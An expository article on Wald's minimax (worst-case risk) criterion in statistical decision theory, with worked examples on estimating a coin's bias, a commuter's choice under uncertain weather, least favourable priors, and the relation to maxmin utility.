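# Worst-Case Risk in Statistical Decision Theory: Wald's Minimax Criterion and Its Relation to Maxmin Choice under Ambiguity

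## What worst-case risk measures and where it came from

Worst-case risk is the expected loss of a statistical procedure when the unknown facts are as unfavourable to it as they can be. It belongs to statistical decision theory, which treats data analysis as a problem of choosing what to do. The mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) set out the theory in a 1939 paper and gave it its final form in a 1950 book. In Wald's scheme, a statistician chooses a rule before seeing any data, and the rule assigns an action to every possible data set. Each rule's expected loss depends on facts the statistician does not know. The worst-case criterion, better known as the minimax criterion, ranks rules by their highest possible expected loss and favours the rule with the lowest.

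### A coin of unknown bias

The problem of estimating a coin's unknown probability p of landing heads from n independent tosses contains every ingredient of the theory.

The *parameter* θ is the unknown fact that determines the distribution of the data, and the parameter space Θ is the set of values it may take. Here θ is p, the probability of heads, and Θ is the interval from 0 to 1. The data are the tosses, and the number of heads X contains all their information about p. An action a is the number reported as the estimate of p. The *loss* L(θ, a) measures how bad it is to take action a when the parameter is θ. A common choice for estimation is squared error, L(p, a) = (a − p)². Reporting 0.6 for a fair coin then gives a loss of 0.01, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

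A *decision rule* δ assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each possible data set. The obvious rule for the coin is to report the sample proportion, X/n.

The rule's *risk function* R(θ, δ) gives, for each θ, the average loss over all the data that θ could generate, with each data set weighted by its probability. In four tosses of a fair coin, for example, the proportion of heads is 0 or 1 with probability 1/16 each, 1/4 or 3/4 with probability 4/16 each, and 1/2 with probability 6/16. The corresponding losses are 1/4, 1/16 and 0, so the risk at θ = 1/2 is 2 × (1/16)(1/4) + 2 × (4/16)(1/16) = 1/16.

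The general formula takes one more step. The number of heads has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the sample proportion has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. An estimator that is right on average has an expected squared error equal to its variance, and therefore

R(p, X/n) = p(1 − p)/n.

Plotted against p, this risk forms an arch. It is zero at both ends, because the estimate is always exact when the coin always lands the same way, and it rises symmetrically to a peak of 1/(4n) at p = 1/2, where p(1 − p) equals 1/4. More tosses lower the arch without changing its shape. With 100 tosses the peak is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 in the estimate.

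The *worst-case risk* of a rule is the supremum of R(θ, δ) over all θ in the parameter space. For the sample proportion, it is 1/(4n). The definition uses the supremum, or least upper bound, because some risk functions approach this bound without reaching it and so have no maximum. A *minimax rule* is one whose worst-case risk is the smallest attainable. An estimator that moves the sample proportion slightly towards 1/2 has a lower worst-case risk, so the sample proportion is not minimax for this problem.

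### The average comes before the worst case

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure* gives the condition for a minimax rule δ* in a form that makes the order of operations plain: for every rival rule δ,

sup over θ of E_θ L(θ, δ*(X)) ≤ sup over θ of E_θ L(θ, δ(X)).

The expectation E_θ is inside the supremum, so worst-case risk averages the loss over the data at each fixed θ and then takes the supremum of those averages over θ. The worst case is therefore over parameters, not over samples.

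A statistician who guarded against the worst sample as well as the worst parameter would have no use for data. A coin with p = 0.01 can land heads on every toss, however improbable that is, and the sample proportion would then be 1 and the loss 0.98. Smaller values of p bring the possible loss as close to 1 as one likes, whether there are ten tosses or ten million. The best protection is to ignore the tosses and report 1/2, for which the loss never exceeds 1/4. Wald's criterion instead weights the loss from each sample by that sample's probability, so the worst-case risk of the sample proportion falls steadily as n grows.

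The drawback is that a low worst-case risk does not guarantee a small loss on any single sample. The figure of 0.0025 for 100 tosses is an average over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. Someone who gets a long run of heads from a fair coin will have a much larger loss.

Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls Wald's theory frequentist because Wald evaluated rules as procedures, chosen before the data arrive, by their mean performance across repeated samples. The theory requires a probability distribution for the data given θ, but not for θ itself.

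Jerzy Neyman, who with Egon Pearson developed the theory of hypothesis tests on which Wald built, used examples to explain why one might refuse to give θ a distribution. His *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (1962) begins with a plant that looks dominant for some trait and descends from a self-fertilised hybrid. Mendel's laws imply that it is a pure dominant with probability 1/3 and a hybrid with probability 2/3, so the problem itself supplies a distribution for the unknown. In a harder case, a physician can reasonably treat a patient's true blood sugar as a random draw from the clinic's population, but may not know that population's distribution. The third example is batches of shoes awaiting inspection. The number of defective pairs in a batch from San Francisco probably has nothing to do with the number in a batch from New York, and Neyman thought it a violent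 stretch to assume that both come from a common distribution. He conceded that where to draw the line between such cases is subjective.

Neyman argued that much can be done without such a distribution. An action based on random data is itself random, and the assumed distributions of the data are enough to compute how often it will be wrong. Neyman regarded this as the decisive idea of the 1930s and Wald's work as its culmination. The risk function gives the result of this kind of computation for each value of θ.

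### Crossing curves and two ways to rank them

Risk functions are curves with no obvious order, and one rule's curve almost never lies below all the others at every θ. The coin example shows why. A rule that always reports 1/2, whatever the tosses show, has risk (p − 1/2)², which is large for a heavily biased coin and zero for a fair one. Any rule whose estimate depends on the tosses has higher risk at p = 1/2. The same argument applies to every other fixed guess, so a rule that was best everywhere would need zero risk everywhere, which is impossible with a finite number of tosses.

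The risk curves of the lazy rule and the sample proportion cross where p differs from 1/2 by 1/(2√(n + 1)). With 100 tosses, the lazy rule has the lower risk only for p between about 0.45 and 0.55.

One can at least discard any rule if another does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. Wald (1942) made this his first principle in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, lectures he had given at Notre Dame the year before, and thought hardly any argument could be made against it. But it usually leaves many rules to choose from, including the lazy rule, so we also need a way to reduce each rule's entire risk curve to a single number.

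The usual alternative to taking the supremum of the risk is to average it. A *prior* π is a probability distribution over parameters, and a *Bayes rule* is a decision rule that minimises the average risk, the integral of R(θ, δ) with respect to π. If the prior is uniform over p from 0 to 1, the average risk of the sample proportion is 1/(6n) and that of the lazy rule is 1/12. The Bayes rule for this prior is (X + 1)/(n + 2), the sample proportion after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, and its average risk is 1/(6(n + 2)). The table gives the risks of all three rules for 100 tosses, in ten-thousandths.

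| | Sample proportion, X/n | Always report 1/2 | (X + 1)/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at p = 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 1.0 |
| Risk at p = 0.1 | 9.0 | 1,600 | 9.3 |
| Risk at p = 0.3 | 21.0 | 400 | 20.3 |
| Risk at p = 0.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| Worst-case risk | 25.0 | 2,500 | 24.0 |
| Average risk, even prior | 16.7 | 833 | 16.3 |

The two summaries rank the rules in the same order here, but they can disagree. Someone who had good reason to think that p lay between 0.48 and 0.52, and who spread a prior evenly over that range, would compute an average risk of 1.3 for the lazy rule and 25 for the sample proportion, and would choose the lazy rule without tossing the coin. The worst-case figures would not change, because they are taken over the whole interval from 0 to 1. This insensitivity to the prior makes the criterion attractive when no prior is available, but it also means that the criterion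 ignores any prior that is available, which is the most natural complaint against it.

Robbins (1951), reviewing Wald's *Statistical decision functions*, presented the average and the supremum as the two alternatives Wald had considered, and described them as extremes of optimism and pessimism about Nature. He suspected that most statisticians were somewhere in between, and had vague feelings about which parameter values were likely but no settled way of using them.

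### From the 1939 paper to the 1950 book

Before Wald, statisticians mostly treated estimation and hypothesis testing as separate subjects, with different standards for a good procedure. His 1939 paper, *Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses*, treated both in a single framework. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds in that paper all the main concepts of the later theory, including loss, risk, Bayes and minimax solutions, though not always under those names. Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and closest collaborator, called the 1939 paper "probably Wald's most important single paper", according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*.

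Hypothesis testing and interval estimation can both be described in terms of risk by setting the loss to 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The risk, or expected loss, is then the probability of being wrong. In a test, the risk at a parameter value where the hypothesis holds is the probability of rejecting it, and the risk at any other value is the probability of failing to reject it. For an interval estimate, the risk is the probability that the interval misses the parameter. A 95% confidence interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, which means that its worst-case risk is at most 5%.

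The scheme also covered problems that were neither testing nor estimation. Wald gave the example of a manufacturer who must keep the quality of a product between two limits and wants to learn from a sample whether it lies below, between or above them. He observed that estimating the quality and seeing where the estimate falls need not be the best procedure for this decision. The best procedure depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, which he said neither mathematics nor statistics could determine. In industrial work the seriousness of a mistake might be measured in money, but in other fields the investigator had to judge it.

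Wald's early defence of using the supremum of the risk rather than an average was modest. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, quotes him in 1939 as saying only that minimising the maximum risk "seems reasonable" when one decides not to consider a prior. Wald did use priors in his 1939 paper, but only to prove theorems and compute solutions. In the Notre Dame lectures, he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct a distribution expressing prior degrees of belief. He also pointed out that under certain conditions the minimax rule has the same risk at every parameter value, so a user can state the risk exactly, much as one states the coverage of a confidence interval. A constant risk is easier to report, but it can still be higher than another rule's risk over most of the parameter space. Wald himself allowed that other definitions of "best", including averages, might deserve study.

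How much of this came from game theory is uncertain, despite the shared vocabulary. In 1928, John von Neumann proved his minimax theorem for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Giocoli reports that Wald knew von Neumann's work well while still in Europe, but the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) notes disagreement about how far the 1939 criterion depended on it. Wald clearly drew on game theory later. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, appeared in 1944, and Wald then recast the statistical problem as a game in which the statistician picks a decision rule, Nature picks θ, and the risk is the statistician's loss. Schneeweiss credits the book with helping to shape the theory's final form but not with its main ideas, which seems the fairest reading of the dates.

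Wald next published *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945), whose title defines the criterion. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) then proved new theorems about zero-sum games and used them mainly to remove restrictions from the statistical theory. An earlier version of the theory had required the class of possible distributions to be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. This excluded even textbook problems such as normal data with known variance and a mean that can be any number, because the class is then unbounded. The 1949 paper dropped the requirement for discrete data, weakened it for continuous data, and showed that minimax rules exist under conditions that most problems in the literature satisfy.

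The 1950 book, also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, collected these results and counted the cost of gathering data as part of the risk, a concern that grew out of Wald's wartime work on inspecting military supplies. Even in the book, Wald was only lukewarm about treating Nature as an opponent, calling the attitude "perhaps not unreasonable". As Robbins pointed out, the statistician wants the risk to be small, but we can hardly say that Nature wants it to be large. Wald died in an air crash in India shortly after the book appeared.

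### From minimax loss to maximin utility

Statisticians usually count losses, which they want to be small, and economists usually count utilities, which they want to be large. The translation is a change of sign. Put U(θ, a) = −L(θ, a). A rule's expected utility at θ is then −R(θ, δ), its lowest expected utility over Θ is minus its worst-case risk, and the rule with the smallest worst-case risk is the rule with the largest minimum expected utility:

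inf over δ of sup over θ of R(θ, δ) = −(sup over δ of inf over θ of E_θ U(θ, δ(X))).

So a minimax rule in losses is a maximin rule in utilities. For the coin, the sample proportion guarantees an expected utility of at least −1/(4n). Manski states the criterion as maximising the minimum welfare attainable across states of nature. Maxmin expected utility, the economists' model of choice when probabilities are unknown, also maximises a minimum.

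Converting a utility U into a statistical loss can take more than a change of sign. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, points out that losses in statistics normally measure how far a decision fell short of the right one, with zero for a correct decision, while a utility can also reflect that some values of θ are better for the decision-maker than others. A farmer may do badly in a drought even after choosing the best possible crop. The notes therefore define the loss as the utility of the best action at a given θ minus the utility of the action taken. Decision theorists call this regret, and minimizing its worst case can lead to a different rule than minimizing the worst case of −U. In the coin problem the two agree, since reporting p exactly gives zero loss whatever p is.

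## Setting up the problem: parameter space, loss and permitted rules

Before comparing rules, a user of the worst-case criterion has to decide which parameter values are possible, what loss to assign to each mistake, and which rules are permitted. These choices matter for any criterion, but more for a supremum than for an average, because a single parameter value can determine a supremum.

### Which parameter values to allow

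A commuter must choose how to get to work without knowing the weather. The losses below come from Simon Fraser University's lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*.

| | Car | Bike | Transit | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Sun | 5 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Worst case | 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 |

The commuter has no data, so a rule is just an action and its risk is its loss. Car and transit tie for the lowest worst-case loss, and staying home has a higher loss than driving in any weather. Suppose the commuter adds an ice storm to the list, in which the loss is 30 for driving, 35 for transit, 60 for cycling and still 25 for staying home. Staying home becomes the minimax choice, however rare ice storms are. If the commuter instead minimised average loss and gave the storm a one in ten thousand chance, adding it would barely change the averages.

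*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) describes Wald's parameter space as the set of values that the decision maker deems possible. The decision maker must therefore include or exclude each value, although plausibility is usually a matter of degree. A sensible check is to find the parameter values at which the leading rules do worst and ask whether those values should determine the choice of rule.

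Often they settle less than one might fear. Suppose we toss a coin once, knowing that its probability of heads p is at most η, a problem that *An elementary approach for minimax estimation of Bernoulli proportion* (2020) sets out in elementary form. A rule here is just two numbers, the estimate a after tails and the estimate b after heads, and its risk under squared error is

R(p, δ) = (1 − p)(p − a)² + p(p − b)².

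With no restriction on p (η = 1), the minimax rule gives 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads, and its risk is 1/16 (0.0625) at every p. The same rule remains minimax for any η down to 3/4, so knowing that p is at most 3/4 does not lower the worst-case risk. If p is at most 1/2, the minimax rule gives about 0.207 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and the worst-case risk falls to about 0.043.

A restriction that looks tight can also leave the minimax risk unchanged. Let X be a single normal observation with variance 1 and unknown mean θ. Reporting X has risk 1 at every θ and is minimax. It remains minimax when we know that θ is at least some number c, even though X will sometimes fall below c, because the problem is as hard as before when θ is far above c. *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) covers this case among others. Bounding θ on both sides, however, can lower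 the minimax risk. If θ lies between −m and m, even the rule that always reports 0 has a worst-case risk of m², which is less than 1 when m is less than 1.

### When every rule has infinite worst-case risk

Suppose a statistician has n independent observations from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown, and the loss from reporting a is (a − μ)². The sample mean has risk σ²/n, which has no upper bound if σ² can be any positive number. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) shows that no other rule avoids this problem. For each fixed σ², every rule has a worst-case risk over μ of at least σ²/n (the next section gives the method of proof), so every rule's worst-case risk is infinite when σ² has no upper limit. Every rule is therefore minimax, including one that reports 17 whatever the data show.

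One solution is to assume that σ² is at most some known M. The sample mean is then minimax, with worst-case risk M/n. Its formula does not involve M, so a bad guess for M makes only the stated worst-case risk wrong. Hoff finds this not entirely satisfying and prefers to change the loss to (a − μ)²/σ². The risk of the sample mean is then 1/n for every μ and σ², and the sample mean is again minimax.

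The new loss measures errors in units of the population's standard deviation, so an error of two kilograms counts for less in a population whose weights vary widely. This may suit a scientist comparing results across studies, but it would not suit a shipper who pays by the kilogram.

Bounding the range of the data also makes the worst case finite, but gives a different estimate. Ferguson and Kuo (1994), in *Minimax Estimation of a Variance*, review the case in which every observation lies between 0 and 1 and the distribution is otherwise arbitrary. The minimax estimate of the mean is (√n × sample mean + 1/2)/(√n + 1), which pulls the sample mean towards the middle of the range. A hundred observations that average 0.9 give an estimate of 0.9 under a bound on the variance and 0.864 under the bound on the range. The range bound is the stronger assumption, since it implies a variance of at most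 1/4, and someone who knows it holds should use it.

### How the loss changes the answer

Dividing the loss by a function of θ repaired the normal problem without changing the estimate, but in the coin problem with n tosses it changes the minimax rule. Under plain squared error, the minimax rule is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), which has risk 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every p. For 100 tosses, this rule is (X + 5)/110 and its risk is 0.00207, while the risk of the sample proportion peaks at 0.0025.

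Now let the loss be (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)), with p strictly between 0 and 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing the sample proportion's earlier risk, p(1 − p)/n, by p(1 − p) leaves 1/n for every p. The sample proportion is also the Bayes rule for a uniform prior under this loss. As Hoff points out, these two facts make it minimax, by an argument given in the next section. The table compares the two rules for 100 tosses, with risks in ten-thousandths.

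| | X/n, plain loss | (X + 5)/110, plain loss | X/n, weighted loss | (X + 5)/110, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 100 | 83 |
| p = 0.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 100 | 98 |
| p = 0.1 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 100 | 230 |
| p = 0.01 | 1.0 | 20.7 | 100 | 2,087 |
| Worst case | 25.0 | 20.7 | 100 | Infinite |

At any given p, the same rule has lower risk under both losses. More generally, multiplying the loss by a positive weight w(θ) multiplies every rule's risk at θ by the same number, so it preserves the ranking of rules at each θ and therefore which rules are admissible. The minimax rule can change, because finding a rule's supremum risk means comparing its risks at different values of θ, and the weights alter those comparisons.

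The weights w(θ) act partly like a prior, because averaging w(θ)R(θ, δ) over a prior π ranks rules the same way as averaging R(θ, δ) over a prior proportional to w(θ)π(θ). Someone who adopts the minimax criterion to avoid judging which parameter values matter most therefore still makes part of that judgment when choosing the loss.

The right loss depends on what p represents. Reporting 0.55 when p is 0.5 and reporting 0.06 when p is 0.01 are equally bad under plain squared error, but the second mistake is about 25 times worse under the weighted loss. The weighted loss seems much closer to what we care about when p is the failure rate of an aircraft part. Plain squared error may be fine for predicting the share of a vote.

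Weights can also produce absurd results. Ferguson and Kuo consider estimating an unknown variance v with loss (a − v)²/v², assuming little about the distribution beyond a finite fourth moment. Always guessing zero has a loss of exactly 1, and no rule has a lower worst-case risk, so it is minimax to ignore the data and report zero, however large the sample. Suppose a distribution gives +1 and −1 with a tiny probability q each and otherwise gives 0. Its variance is 2q, and a sample of any fixed size will almost certainly be all zeros if q is small enough. If a rule responds to all zeros with a positive guess, its loss grows without limit as q shrinks, whereas a guess of zero has a loss of 1. The result is due to the loss function, which is at most 1 for an underestimate but has no upper limit for an overestimate.

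Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the usual argument for squared error as a default, which is that any smooth, symmetric, strictly convex loss that is smallest for a correct estimate looks like a parabola near that point. This is a good argument for small errors, but large errors may determine the worst case. Rougier also describes a public contest where squared error was a poor choice. Netflix asked entrants to predict how clients would rate films from one to five, and scored the entries by squared error. But the company would recommend only films with a predicted rating of five, so it would be harmed mainly when a client disliked a recommended film.

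Clinical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that the theory of testing does not justify this asymmetry, and that the convention does not account for how much each mistake harms patients. For the worst case to mean something to patients, the loss has to include the size of that harm.

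### Lotteries and the risk set

Driving and taking transit both have a worst-case loss of 5 for the commuter. Suppose the commuter drives with probability λ and takes transit otherwise. The expected loss is 3λ + 5(1 − λ) = 5 − 2λ in rain and 5λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 3λ in sun. Raising λ lowers the expected loss in rain and raises it in sun, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 3/5. The worst-case expected loss is then 3.8, below the 5 from either driving or transit alone.

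The 3.8 is an expected loss, and no single day has that loss. It is lower than 5 because we average over the lottery before taking the worst weather, just as the risk function averages over the data before we take the worst θ. If the weather could depend on the outcome of the lottery, the worst case would still be 5.

We can plot each action as a point, with its risk in rain on one axis and its risk in sun on the other. A lottery between two actions lies on the straight line joining their points, and all possible lotteries form the *risk set*, the smallest convex shape that contains the actions' points. The admissible rules lie along its lower-left edge, which here runs from bike to transit to car.

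The minimax point is where a square with one corner at the origin, growing outward, first touches the risk set. Every point on the square's top and right-hand sides has the same worst-case risk. In this example the square first touches the set with its corner, at (3.8, 3.8), where the two risks are equal, but in other problems they can differ. If the commuter has no car, rain is the worst case for every remaining choice except staying home, where the weather makes no difference. Transit is then minimax, with risks of 5 and 2, and no lottery improves on it. The statement in Simon Fraser University's notes that a minimax procedure has constant risk therefore needs qualifications, which the notes partly supply. An admissible minimax rule is Bayes for some prior, and its risk is constant only where that prior puts weight.

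Allowing lotteries can also rule out an action that would otherwise be chosen. Suppose a taxi costs 4.5 in rain and 4 in sun. Neither car nor transit beats it in both kinds of weather, and it is the best single action because its worst case, 4.5, is the lowest. But the lottery costs 3.8 on average in both, so the taxi is inadmissible once lotteries are available. Rougier also illustrates a rule that only a randomised rule dominates.

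Whether to allow lotteries depends on the problem. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) showed in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* that non-randomised estimates suffice whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is, because the loss from reporting the average of a lottery's possible estimates is no greater than the lottery's expected loss. Lotteries can matter when the choice is between distinct actions, but a doctor may reasonably refuse to draw lots for a patient's treatment. A health planner can sometimes get the same effect as a lottery by giving each treatment to a fixed fraction of a large population, as in Manski and Tetenov's treatment problem.

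One can also narrow the permitted rules for convenience, sometimes with very little effect on performance. Ferguson and Kuo found that, for estimating the variance p(1 − p) of a coin toss from four tosses, the best rule of any kind improves on the best linear function of the sample variance by only 0.00000047.

### Whether to average the loss at all

So far we have used the mean loss over possible data sets. Manski and Tetenov regard this as a further choice, surprisingly restrictive in an otherwise general theory, and see no compelling reason to use only the mean. They do require respect for stochastic dominance, which means that we should prefer one rule to another if, whatever θ is, it is never more likely to produce a loss above any given level and is sometimes less likely to. Quantiles also meet this requirement. The λ-quantile of the loss is roughly the level that the loss stays at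 or below with probability λ, and the corresponding criterion minimises the largest λ-quantile over θ.

The best defence of using the mean is that losses may be negative utilities. If the utility scale is constructed so that a person ranks gambles with known probabilities by their average utility, the mean is correct by construction. Squared error can rarely be justified this way, and Manski and Tetenov add that later work has questioned the axioms behind such scales.

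Summarizing the loss by its mean can hide large differences in the size of rare losses. Suppose we want to estimate a mean from n observations, knowing only that their variance is at most σ². The sample mean is minimax for expected squared error, with worst-case risk σ²/n. But for any small probability d, some distribution gives it a loss above σ²/(e·n·d) with probability at least d, where e is about 2.718. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, contrast this with the median-of-means estimator, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and reports the median of the averages. With probability at least 1 − d, its loss is at most a constant times σ² log(1/d)/n. As d goes from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the sample mean's bound grows a hundredfold, while the median-of-means bound grows by two-thirds. A drawback of median-of-means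 is that it depends on d, so the user has to pick a confidence level in advance.

Under quantile risk, it also no longer matters whether we use squared or absolute error. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024), in *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk*, prove that a rule that is minimax for a quantile stays minimax under strictly increasing, left-continuous transformations of the loss. Dividing the loss by something that depends on θ still matters, because it transforms the loss differently at each θ. Unbounded variance is still a problem in the normal model, because every quantile of the error grows with σ.

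In treatment choice, maximizing the worst-case mean can make data worthless. Suppose an old treatment is known to succeed half the time, and a new one succeeds either 30% or 80% of the time. If the new treatment is worse, a trial-based rule that picks the wrong treatment 5% of the time has an expected success rate of 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.49. We can guarantee 0.5 by ignoring the trial, so the worst-case criterion favours doing so, even though the trial-based rule would average 0.785 if the new treatment is better. If we instead judge rules by the 10% quantile of the success rate, the trial-based rule scores 0.5 when the new treatment is worse, because the 5% chance of error is below 10%, and 0.8 when it is better. It ties with the old treatment in the worst case and beats it otherwise. Manski and Tetenov suggest that maximin choice may be more palatable when it uses quantiles instead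 of means.

The same feature is the main objection to quantiles. A 10% quantile does not distinguish a 5% chance of a slightly worse treatment from a 5% chance of a fatal one, which is awkward for anyone who uses worst-case reasoning out of fear of disaster. A more extreme quantile helps, but some probability always remains beyond it, and the losses there can be arbitrarily large.

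## Finding a minimax rule by playing against Nature

Minimising worst-case risk directly is hard because the worst parameter value depends on the rule. We can instead use Wald's game against Nature, in which the statistician loses R(θ, δ). We guess a good strategy for Nature, find the statistician's best reply, and check whether Nature could do better against that reply. If not, the reply is minimax.

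### A prior as Nature's strategy

If Nature had to name a single θ in advance, the statistician could report it. Nature therefore needs to randomise, which it does by drawing θ from a prior π. The statistician then loses the average risk under π, written r(π, δ). *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th Kind* (Hamze Bajgiran, Batlle Franch and colleagues, 2021) sets out this game for squared error and notes that only Nature needs to randomise, because the statistician gains nothing by randomising when the loss is convex. The prior is used only to prove results about rules, so nobody has to believe that θ came from π.

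Let B(π) be the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve under π, and let V be the minimax risk. An average cannot exceed a supremum, so for every rule δ and every prior π

B(π) ≤ r(π, δ) ≤ sup over θ of R(θ, δ).

B(π) does not depend on δ, so it is still a lower bound when we choose δ to make the right-hand side as small as possible. Hence

B(π) ≤ V.

Every prior gives a lower bound on the minimax risk, and every rule gives an upper bound. A least favourable prior gives the highest lower bound.

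We can apply these bounds to the commuter from the last section. If it rains with probability q, the average loss is 5 − 2q for driving, 2 + 3q for transit, 8q for cycling and 25 for staying home. At q = 0.5 transit has the lowest average loss, 3.5, so no choice or lottery can guarantee less than 3.5. At q = 0.6 the lowest average loss is 3.8, for both driving and transit, which raises the bound to 3.8. We already have a lottery that guarantees 3.8, so it is minimax. A 60% chance of rain is least favourable, because at any other q either driving or transit has an average loss below 3.8.

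### A test for minimax rules

The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose δ* is a Bayes rule for some prior π, and its worst-case risk equals its average risk under π. Then for any rival rule δ

sup over θ of R(θ, δ) ≥ r(π, δ) ≥ r(π, δ*) = sup over θ of R(θ, δ*).

The middle inequality holds because δ* minimises average risk under π, and the final equality holds by assumption. No other rule has a lower worst-case risk, so δ* is minimax. If δ* is the only Bayes rule for π, the middle inequality is strict for every other rule, and δ* is the only minimax rule.

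The prior π is also least favourable. Under any other prior π′, the best rule does at least as well as δ*, so B(π′) ≤ r(π′, δ*). This average risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk of δ*, which equals B(π), so B(π′) ≤ B(π).

The average can equal the supremum only if π puts all its weight on parameter values where the risk of δ* is highest. So we need a prior concentrated where its own Bayes rule has the highest risk. With such a prior and rule, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a saddle point. It is easy to check whether a guessed prior meets this condition, but the condition doesn't show how to find one.

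A Bayes rule with the same risk at every θ is minimax, because its average risk equals its worst-case risk. Peterson (1952), in *Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates*, derives this as a corollary of a slightly looser condition. A constant-risk rule is minimax if, for each rival rule, there is some prior under which the rival does no better on average. The prior may differ from one rival to the next.

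Constant risk does not by itself make a rule minimax. If we estimate a normal mean under squared error from a single observation X with variance 1, the estimate X + 1 has risk 2 whatever the mean is, while X has risk 1. The rule must also be Bayes, or close to it in a sense explained below. As the last section noted, the sample proportion meets both requirements when we divide squared error by p(1 − p), so it is minimax under that loss.

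### The coin

Under plain squared error the sample proportion does not have constant risk, so we need a different rule. A convenient family of priors for p is Beta(c, c), with density proportional to p^(c−1)(1 − p)^(c−1). Setting c = 1 gives the uniform prior, and larger c concentrates the prior around 1/2. We use only symmetric priors because the problem is the same if we relabel heads and tails.

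The Bayes rule under squared error is the mean of p given the data, since the mean is the value with the smallest expected squared distance from p. To find it, multiply the prior density by the probability of X heads in n tosses, which is proportional to p^X(1 − p)^(n−X). The result is another beta distribution, with exponents X + c − 1 and n − X + c − 1 and mean

δ(X) = (X + c)/(n + 2c).

This amounts to adding c imaginary heads and c imaginary tails to the record. The risk of any estimator under squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Here the variance is np(1 − p)/(n + 2c)² and the bias is c(1 − 2p)/(n + 2c). Since (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the two parts add up to

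R(p, δ) = [c² + (n − 4c²)p(1 − p)]/(n + 2c)².

The risk depends on p only through the term with the factor n − 4c², which vanishes when c = √n/2. With that choice the rule is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk at every p is

(n/4)/(n + √n)² = 1/(4(√n + 1)²).

This rule is a Bayes rule with constant risk, so it is minimax, and Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is a least favourable prior. It is the only minimax rule, because this prior has only one Bayes rule under squared error. This confirms the risks that the last section gave without proof, which were 0.00207 for 100 tosses (against a maximum of 0.0025 for the sample proportion) and 1/16 for a single toss.

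Other values of c fail the test but still give bounds. Averaging the risk formula over the Beta(c, c) prior gives B(π) = c/(2(2c + 1)(n + 2c)). The table shows both bounds for 100 tosses, in ten-thousandths.

| Prior | Bayes rule | Average risk (lower bound on V) | Worst-case risk (upper bound on V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | (X + 1)/102 | 16.3 | 24.0 |
| Beta(2, 2) | (X + 2)/104 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
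| Beta(5, 5) | (X + 5)/110 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Beta(10, 10) | (X + 10)/120 | 19.8 | 69.4 |

When c is below 5, the risk is highest at p = 1/2, so Nature would gain by moving prior weight towards the middle. When c is above 5, the risk is highest at 0 and 1, and Nature would gain by moving weight towards those ends. Values near 1/2 help Nature because the tosses are most variable there, but if the prior put all its weight on 1/2, the statistician could report 1/2 and lose nothing.

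The least favourable prior would be a strange opinion to hold about a coin, because it depends on the number of tosses, and nobody's view of a coin should depend on how often they plan to toss it. The prior tightens from Beta(5, 5) for 100 tosses to Beta(50, 50) for 10,000. It is also not unique, because the Bayes rule for n tosses depends only on the first n + 1 moments of the prior, so any other prior with the same moments is least favourable too. For a single toss, a prior that gives probability 1/2 each to p = 0.146 and p = 0.854 leads to the same rule as Beta(1/2, 1/2).

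The minimax rule's advantage over the sample proportion also shrinks with more tosses. Its worst-case risk is 17% lower with 100 tosses but only 2% lower with 10,000, and when the coin is heavily biased its risk is higher than the sample proportion's.

### A mean between −m and m

Constant risk is a special feature of the coin problem. Suppose instead that X is a single normal observation with variance 1 and a mean θ known to lie between −m and m. The minimax rule's risk then varies with θ, and the least favourable prior puts its weight on a few isolated points.

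A natural guess for Nature is to give probability 1/2 to each end of the interval. After we observe x, the probabilities of θ = m and θ = −m are proportional to e^(mx) and e^(−mx), and the Bayes estimate is their weighted average:

δ(x) = m(e^(mx) − e^(−mx))/(e^(mx) + e^(−mx)) = m·tanh(mx).

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from −m to m. By the test above, it is minimax if its risk is highest at the two ends. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that this holds when the interval is small, up to about two standard deviations wide, and that the rule is then the unique minimax estimator. The limit is the value of m at which the risk at θ = 0 equals the risk at the ends. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) gives this value as 1.0567.

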